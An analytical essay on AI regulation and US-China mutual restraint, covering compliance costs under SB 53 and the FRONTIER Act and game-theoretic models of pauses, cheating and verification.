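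The most useful comparison for AI comes from Europe's carbon market, which makes large plants pay for their emissions but exempts small ones. Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016), in *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change*, compared companies in the market with similar companies whose plants were too small to be included. They found that regulation increased low-carbon patents by as much as 10% among the regulated companies, with no fall in their other patents.

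An AI rule might have a similar effect on safety research, such as better tests or stronger security for models, but only if it rewards the results. A company in the carbon market saves money with every tonne it avoids emitting, while a developer that makes its model much safer still has the same paperwork under SB 53. The AI Futures Project's proposal to let a company move faster if it can show lower risk is closer to the carbon market, because the company would benefit from inventing a way to reduce risk. Nobody has tried such a rule for AI, and it would depend on measuring risk, which can't be done nearly as precisely as measuring carbon emissions.

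### Do rules for the largest developers protect them?

AI rules with a high threshold should at first help new competitors, since only the leading companies pay to comply. Critics of AI regulation often warn that it will instead protect those companies from competition. In the sponsors' announcement, Representative Scott Franklin defended the FRONTIER Act on the grounds that it would focus on a "handful of companies" and leave start-ups alone (Office of Rep. Obernolte).

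The risk comes later, when a challenger grows past the threshold. A company that just qualifies for the FRONTIER Act's middle tier spends about $333 million a year on AI development, so compliance costs of $25 million would equal 7.5% of that spending, compared with 0.75% for a company just entering the top tier. The Act reduces this difference by giving the top tier more duties, but entering the middle tier could still be painful. Governments could phase in the duties over two or three years, or let a new entrant share an auditor's preparatory work with other companies.

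Compliance is unlikely to be the main barrier to challengers, though. Training a frontier model already requires chips, power and scarce researchers, which together cost billions of dollars. An extra 7.5% might determine whether a company already struggling to raise money survives, but it is small compared with the leaders' existing advantages.

Large developers can also benefit by shaping the rules around what they already do. Anthropic published its own proposal for a transparency law while state legislators were writing theirs, and the laws that passed have much in common with it. This kept costs down for every company that already worked that way, but the laws could be harder to comply with for a newcomer with a different approach to safety. Outside auditors would be less of a problem if they judged results instead of whether a company followed the usual procedures.

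High thresholds can also exempt companies that the rules should cover. Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act reserve their heavier duties for developers with substantial revenue. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but nothing to sell would be exempt from those duties, even if it trained one of the world's most capable models and used it to build the next one.

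## Does a country lose its lead by restraining its developers, and does mutual verification change that?

The safety rules now in force in California and Europe mostly require reports and tests, so they give foreign rivals little chance to catch up. A cap on training or a pause would give rivals a much better chance. American officials give this as their main reason for resisting such limits, and a Chinese promise to accept the same limits would reassure them only if they could check that China was keeping it.

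### The case against restraint

The strongest version of the objection is that a country that restrains its developers will fall behind one that doesn't. The rival may promise to stop too but continue in secret, and inspectors may discover this too late for anyone to respond. The honest country would then have given up its lead for nothing.

How much this matters depends on what the lead is worth. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes him and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wanted democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Amodei later argued that if companies in democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and that nobody had a meaningful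 way to enforce a slowdown. Bessent makes a similar argument when he claims that American laboratories must stay ahead of dangerous Chinese models.

Others doubt that the two governments would agree on anything important. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, expected little agreement on AI from the September summit between Trump and Xi. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) was also cautious but warned against ruling out an agreement between the two leaders.

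### What company employees and leaders asked for

In the July letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not call for an immediate slowdown. Fortune (2026) described the tools as a way to slow AI down if that ever became necessary.

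The signatories accepted much of the case against acting alone. They wrote that every company and country faced intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the world lacked the means to slow everyone together. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that no actor was willing to stop alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

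In September, Amodei warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). He called for a slower pace worldwide, independent auditors to check companies' safety, and global cooperation on rules, as Isaac (2026) reported for The New York Times in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*. He was proposing a slowdown rather than a halt, and wrote that "Progress will still seem fast." Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said they agreed that the pace should be slower.

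ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) noted that putting the idea into practice would be harder. A shared slowdown could also suit companies that are already ahead, so their support does not show that it would benefit smaller developers. Trump was unconvinced. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported his view that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns.

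### Would China accept second place?

China has its own reason to distrust a slowdown. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Mark Beall, an American who discussed AI with Communist Party advisers and laboratory directors in Beijing, reports a similar worry in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*. He says he told a Chinese counterpart that the United States and the Soviet Union had taken more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build towards nuclear coordination, and the counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

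Both accounts come from Americans, so they are limited evidence of what Xi's government would accept. But the worry is reasonable, and it depends on the kind of limit. Halving both countries' speed would lengthen the American lead, while a fixed ceiling would let China catch up. Each government could therefore support mutual restraint in principle but reject the form the other preferred.

### How quickly would a rival catch up?

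Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a mathematical model of this problem in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). Gan imagines two countries at the point where AI can do all the engineering work of AI research. At full speed, the leader would need 18 months to get from there to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower is six months behind.

The follower improves in two ways. It does its own research, and it learns from the leader's published ideas, products and perhaps stolen secrets. Gan calls the second process diffusion. The follower can copy quickly while the leader is far ahead, but there is less left to copy as it gets closer. If the leader stops completely, then

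months to catch up = ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *δ*

where *δ* is the share of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month by copying, and *u* is how fast it advances by copying relative to its own research at the start.

Suppose the gap is 100 points. Each month, the follower gains 3.4 points from its own research and closes 13.3% of the remaining gap by copying, so it starts by gaining almost 17 points a month. It gains less from copying as the gap shrinks, so it is still 31 points behind after six months and takes 12 months to catch up. At its starting speed, it would have caught up in six months.

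The leader could therefore pause alone for almost a year and still be ahead. It could also slow down for much longer. In Gan's full model, the leader normally uses half its compute to improve its models, but it would keep its lead indefinitely if it used 0.86%. If it used 0.5%, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months.

These results are reassuring mainly because Gan's follower is so weak on its own. Its research achieves only what the leader could achieve with 1.7% of its compute, and copying accounts for 81% of its initial progress. These figures follow from two judgments by the AI Futures Project, not from measurements in China or anywhere else. The project put the follower's lag at four to eight months and its catch-up time at roughly 12 months. The simple formula implies that copying provides 94% of the follower's progress if the lag is four months and 58% if it is eight.

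### Slowing down alone can increase the danger

A country usually restrains its developers to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but a foreign rival can cause one too. The table shows Gan's estimates of the chance that either country causes a catastrophe. The middle column assumes that the danger ends when the first country develops AI that is better than top scientists, perhaps because it can then protect everyone. The last column assumes that the danger continues until both countries have such AI.

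| What the countries do | Danger ends with the first | Danger continues until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7% | 79% |
| The leader alone puts 5% of compute into better models and 25% into safety | 41% | 86% |
| The leader alone does research only with older models | 87% | 97% |
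| The leader alone obeys a monthly limit on risk | 97% | 99% |

The rules in the last two rows resemble the AI Futures Project's proposals for American companies. In the model, both rules make the leader safer if it has no foreign rival, but if a rival is racing, they make the world more dangerous than having no rule. They slow the leader most near the end, when AI systems are most capable, which gives the rival time to reach the same dangerous level with less safety research.

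In this model, a mutual pause reduces risk only slightly more than a pause of the same length by the leader alone. A 12-month pause by both countries leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 29% if only the leader pauses. The main advantage of a mutual pause is that it can last longer, because it doesn't shrink the leader's lead. But if the danger lasts until both countries finish, even a two-year mutual pause leaves a very high risk.

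All these percentages are based on an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe if the leader develops AI at full speed. Gan says they describe a scenario and are not estimates. The comparison between policies is more useful than any single figure, but it too could change with different assumptions.

### What would stop a country from cheating?

If both countries promise to pause, each may be tempted to continue in secret. Gan represents this with four possible results for a country and gives each a value:

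- Both countries pause: 2.5
- It advances and its rival never responds: 3.2
- Both countries race: 1.0
- It waits while its rival advances: 0.6

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries prefer a shared pause to a race, but without monitoring each would do better by advancing, whatever the other did. Monitoring changes this if it catches enough cheating in time for the honest country to restart its own programme. The cheater is then back in a race worth 1.0. Its expected result is

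value of cheating = chance of success × 3.2 + chance of discovery × 1.0

Once the chance of discovery reaches about 32%, a country that cheats can expect a payoff no better than the 2.5 it would get by keeping its promise. Monitoring can therefore deter cheating even if it would usually fail to detect it, which is the best reply to the objection that inspectors will never be perfect.

This reply is incomplete because, at that level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that chance to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, which would cost each country more than three times what it gains from the pause. A government that trusted its rival to calculate carefully might accept the lower level of monitoring, but a defence ministry worried about a reckless rival leader probably would not.

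The honest country must also be willing to respond to cheating. If a race is very dangerous, it may prefer to keep waiting even after it discovers that its rival has cheated, and the rival may count on this. When Gan applies the model's own high risks to the game, an agreement can't hold until about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and it stops holding after about ten months. When Gan lowers the initial risk of catastrophe to 25%, the pause becomes less valuable and the agreement fails almost immediately.

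### Why time runs out

In Gan's main example, the response window is the time a secret programme needs to catch up with the paused leader. The window is 12 months when the pause begins, but it shrinks even if both countries keep their promises.

This is because they keep installing chips, which they use for customers and safety research. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, roughly the fourfold annual growth in chip production that Plan A would allow. After two years there is 16 times as much compute. Gan also assumes that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, so a secret project that starts in month 24 can do its own research four times as fast as one that started on the first day. Copying doesn't speed up in the same way, so the response window falls by about half rather than three quarters.

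When inspectors have less time, they need to look harder. In Gan's example, the cost to each country of enough monitoring to deter cheating is

monitoring cost = 10.34 ÷ response window in months

Each country gains 1.5 from a pause (the difference between 2.5 and 1.0), so it will not pay more than that.

| Months since the pause began | Response window in months | Monitoring cost | Value of the pause after paying |
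|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, the necessary monitoring costs so much that the pause is worth less than the 1.0 each country could get by racing, and voluntary cooperation ends. This happens even if neither country has cheated, and the gap between their models hasn't changed.

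If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would hold through month 31.8. By then, too little of the planned 36-month pause would remain for a cheater to catch up before the leader restarted. If monitoring cost twice as much, no agreement could begin, because enough monitoring would cost 1.72 even on the first day. Research on cheaper verification could therefore matter more than extending the American lead by a few months.

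Slow governments would lose much of this time. If the honest country needed one month to restart after discovering a violation, cooperation would last until month 14.8 instead of month 18.9. With a two-month delay, it would last until month 10.9. Such delays seem likely. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, warn that AI is moving too fast for most institutions, including governments, to keep up. An inspection standard could also become outdated during the pause, because inspectors who take ten months to find a secret programme are fast enough at the start but too slow a year later.

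Some terms could make an agreement last longer. Gan estimates that cooperation would last through month 25.5 if the two countries also promised to do equal amounts of safety research and inspectors could verify this. Slower growth in compute should also help, since cooperation ends earlier, in month 10.9, if compute doubles every three months instead of six. But a limit on new chips would hurt cloud companies and their customers, who would be largely unaffected by a pause in training alone. Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years, so it would need much better terms or much cheaper monitoring than Gan's main example.

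### What the numbers leave out

Nobody knows how much a country would value keeping control of AI, or coming first. Gan says that no evidence guides the values in the game, and the costs of monitoring are equally hypothetical, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The direction of the effects seems more reliable: more compute shortens the response window, while cheaper monitoring makes a short one easier to tolerate.

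The model includes only the money and effort that monitoring takes, not the risk of exposing secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main reason arms control is rare. If that risk increased the burden of monitoring on each government by about 75%, an agreement could not begin even in Gan's favourable example. A guarded room that kept secrets from inspectors could therefore be worth much more than the money it saved.

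The model also handles lost innovation poorly. Gan puts the cost of developing AI throughout the period at 0.8 and the cost of pausing at 0.2, so a country saves money by stopping. A government that expected new models to produce valuable medicines or software would put the cost of pausing higher. If that cost were 0.5 for both countries, the same formulas would require a response window of 13.6 months, but only 12 are available, so the agreement would fail on the first day. Whether mutual restraint is worthwhile may depend more on the value of the products it delays than on the quality of the inspectors.

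Gan also leaves out false alarms, which could end an agreement that both sides were keeping. On the other hand, the game has only one round of decisions. Countries that expected to renew the agreement many times would have more to lose by cheating, which should make cooperation easier than it is in the model.

### Is secretly winning better than keeping the deal?

Katzke and Futerman describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because each country wants to cooperate as long as it expects the other to do the same. They argue that a country would be better off if neither side built superintelligence than if it won the race, for three reasons. A rival might attack before the project was finished, the winner might lose control of its system, and even a controlled system would give a few people enough power to end democracy.

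In their example, a country gets 10 if both cooperate, 1 if both race, 2 if it alone races, and 0 if it alone cooperates. Suppose it thinks there is a chance *p* that its rival will cooperate. Cooperating is the better choice if

10 × *p* > 2 × *p* + 1 × (1 − *p*)

which is true whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. With numbers like these, even poor verification could provide enough confidence. In Gan's game, by contrast, no level of trust is enough without a credible response to cheating.

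The two models differ mainly in the value they assign to winning alone, which depends on whether a government believes it could control what it built. Katzke and Futerman describe a case in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise. If losing control and losing to China are equally bad, the United States builds it. It would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure that China would too, compared with 11% in their main example.

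One reply is that the argument for racing also gives a reason not to race. An AI that could overwhelm every army would be catastrophic if its owner lost control of it, and it would probably have to improve so quickly that control was unusually difficult. This reply is persuasive against someone who expects a decisive military advantage and only a small danger, but less persuasive against a government that mainly wants a commercial lead. However, such a government also has less reason to treat second place as a disaster, so it has weaker grounds for refusing all restraint.

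Katzke and Futerman are probably too optimistic about detection. They expect a superintelligence project to need huge new data centres that would be easy to distinguish from civilian ones. But companies now use the same data centres to serve customers and to automate their research, so satellite images alone would reveal little. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that training spread across several sites or more efficient algorithms would make control harder.

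### How good must detection be?

Aarne and Petrie, whose proposal for security processors would let chips report or block forbidden work, use a similar model to ask when a deal would be stable. They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1, and assume that losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe, with both worth 0. Keeping the agreement is better if

value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × cheater's chance of winning < 1

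If winning is worth 1.5 and a race has a 10% chance of catastrophe, the agreement is stable as long as the first country to cheat has less than a 74% chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie think fast detection could keep the chance below that threshold. If inspectors discovered every violation immediately, the cheater would have little head start and might have close to a 50% chance of winning.

The result depends heavily on how much a government wants to win. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56%. If it is worth 3, the limit falls to 37%, and a country with an even chance would cheat even if it expected to be caught immediately. Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that most states would rather lose to other people than be destroyed by AI, which makes cheating more attractive than it is in their formula.

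Chips that can block forbidden work could leave an honest country further behind than chips that only report it. If one country found a way around the block, its rival's chips would still be restricted, and the cheater could gain a large lead. With chips that only report, the honest country could respond at once, but both countries might then suddenly turn all their chips to the work they had agreed to avoid.

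A leading country may also refuse to join. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a deal could still appeal to a country with an 80% chance of winning, but under their own example values it would not, because racing would be worth 1.08 times as much to that country as the deal (1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8). The follower would have to offer concessions that made the deal about 8% more valuable to the leader, or the leader would have to believe that the chance of catastrophe was at least 17%.

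### Bargaining over the terms

Goldstein and Salib would put pressure on the follower instead. They want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" so that China agrees to pace AI jointly. Their reasoning is that China would get less by refusing than from a fair agreement.

In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity increases its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, and cutting the speed of its own research by a quarter increases it to 13.5. Both changes represent limits on chips. Halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader, which represents better protection of research secrets, increases the time to 14.9 months. Gan doesn't estimate what any of these measures would cost or whether they are feasible.

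Pressure could also backfire. It would give China another reason to believe that the United States wanted to keep it weak, and to rely more on its own chips. It might also tempt Washington to demand one-sided terms. In Gan's main example, each country expects half the control over AI's future if the two race or both pause, and cooperation lasts until month 18.9. If the leader expects 55%, the follower has less to gain by cooperating, and cooperation ends in month 10.8. At 60%, it ends in month 2.9. If the follower expects 55%, cooperation lasts until month 25.7.

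These figures support the Chinese objection to permanent second place, because a country has less reason to keep a deal that leaves it far behind. The threat of throttling is therefore more useful for getting China to sign a balanced agreement than an unequal one. American officials would still have to persuade Congress that a balanced agreement is better than staying ahead.

### If the lead is decisive

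These results depend on what counts as a decisive lead. Gan's main example treats the honest country's position as lost once the cheater overtakes it. But in the same scenario, if a follower cheated from the first day and overtook a leader that waited the full 36 months, the leader would still be first to build AI better than top scientists. Once ahead, the follower would have nobody to copy and would advance at only 13% of the leader's speed. A breakout would therefore matter only if the temporary lead were useful in itself, for example in a cyberattack.

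If even a short lead could defeat a nuclear power, verification would need to be much faster, but the race would also be more dangerous. Katzke and Futerman point out that a country facing permanent defeat might attack its rival's data centres before the project was complete. If spying were easy, that country could instead keep up by stealing the results. Racing for a decisive lead could therefore end in war or no lead at all, which makes mutual restraint more attractive. However, a mistake about the other side's compliance would also do much more harm if a short lead were decisive.

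### If the gap is small

A country with a small lead can pause alone only briefly before losing it, and a small lead also makes a mutual agreement harder to keep. The table shows how long cooperation lasts in Gan's model with different rivals.

| Rivals | Response window at the start | Last month of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Follower six months behind, 81% of its progress from copying | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
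| Follower six months behind, 41% of its progress from copying | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| Follower six months behind, with equal compute and no copying | 4.4 months | Never begins |
| Equal rivals, where a 6-month lead is decisive | 6.0 months | Never begins |
| Equal rivals, where a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 months | 12.4 |
| Equal rivals, where an 18-month lead is decisive | 18.0 months | 22.8 |

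A follower's copying slows as it catches up, but its own research doesn't. If China had plenty of chips, the United States would therefore have less time to respond than if China mostly copied, even if China were six months behind today in both cases. If monitoring cost half as much, the necessary window would fall to about 3.4 months, and an agreement could begin even with the equal-compute follower in the third row. So verification is most valuable when it would be most dangerous for one country to pause alone.

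This weakens a common argument for waiting until the United States has a bigger lead. Gan's results suggest that a bigger lead would make an agreement easier to keep, but the opportunity for one could disappear if China's compute grows faster than expected while the United States waits. The model doesn't predict which is more likely, because Gan takes the growth of compute as given.

### If open-weight models spread

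When a leader publishes its models' weights, the follower can copy the leader faster. In the example with a gap of 100 points, doubling the rate of copying cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about eight. Rivals can also learn from a closed model by training on its answers, which is called distillation. According to Willison (2026), Amodei called in July for a crackdown on large-scale distillation while saying that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

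The effect of publishing open-weight models depends on who publishes them. Many come from Chinese developers, and if China is behind, publishing them does little to help it catch up with the United States. It can, however, help developers in third countries, whom a US-China agreement would not restrain. The two countries could stop publishing new models but could not withdraw those already released. If developers elsewhere kept improving those models during a pause, the United States and China could both lose ground even if both complied with the agreement.

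Plan A would keep advanced weights secret but publish the research behind them. In Gan's terms, this would probably speed up copying and shorten the response window, but it could also make the follower safer. In one scenario, the danger lasts until both countries finish, and the leader spends much more on safety than usual. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 90% to 35% if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress. Sharing safety methods while protecting those that make models more capable would give both countries the most time, but many discoveries improve both safety and capability.
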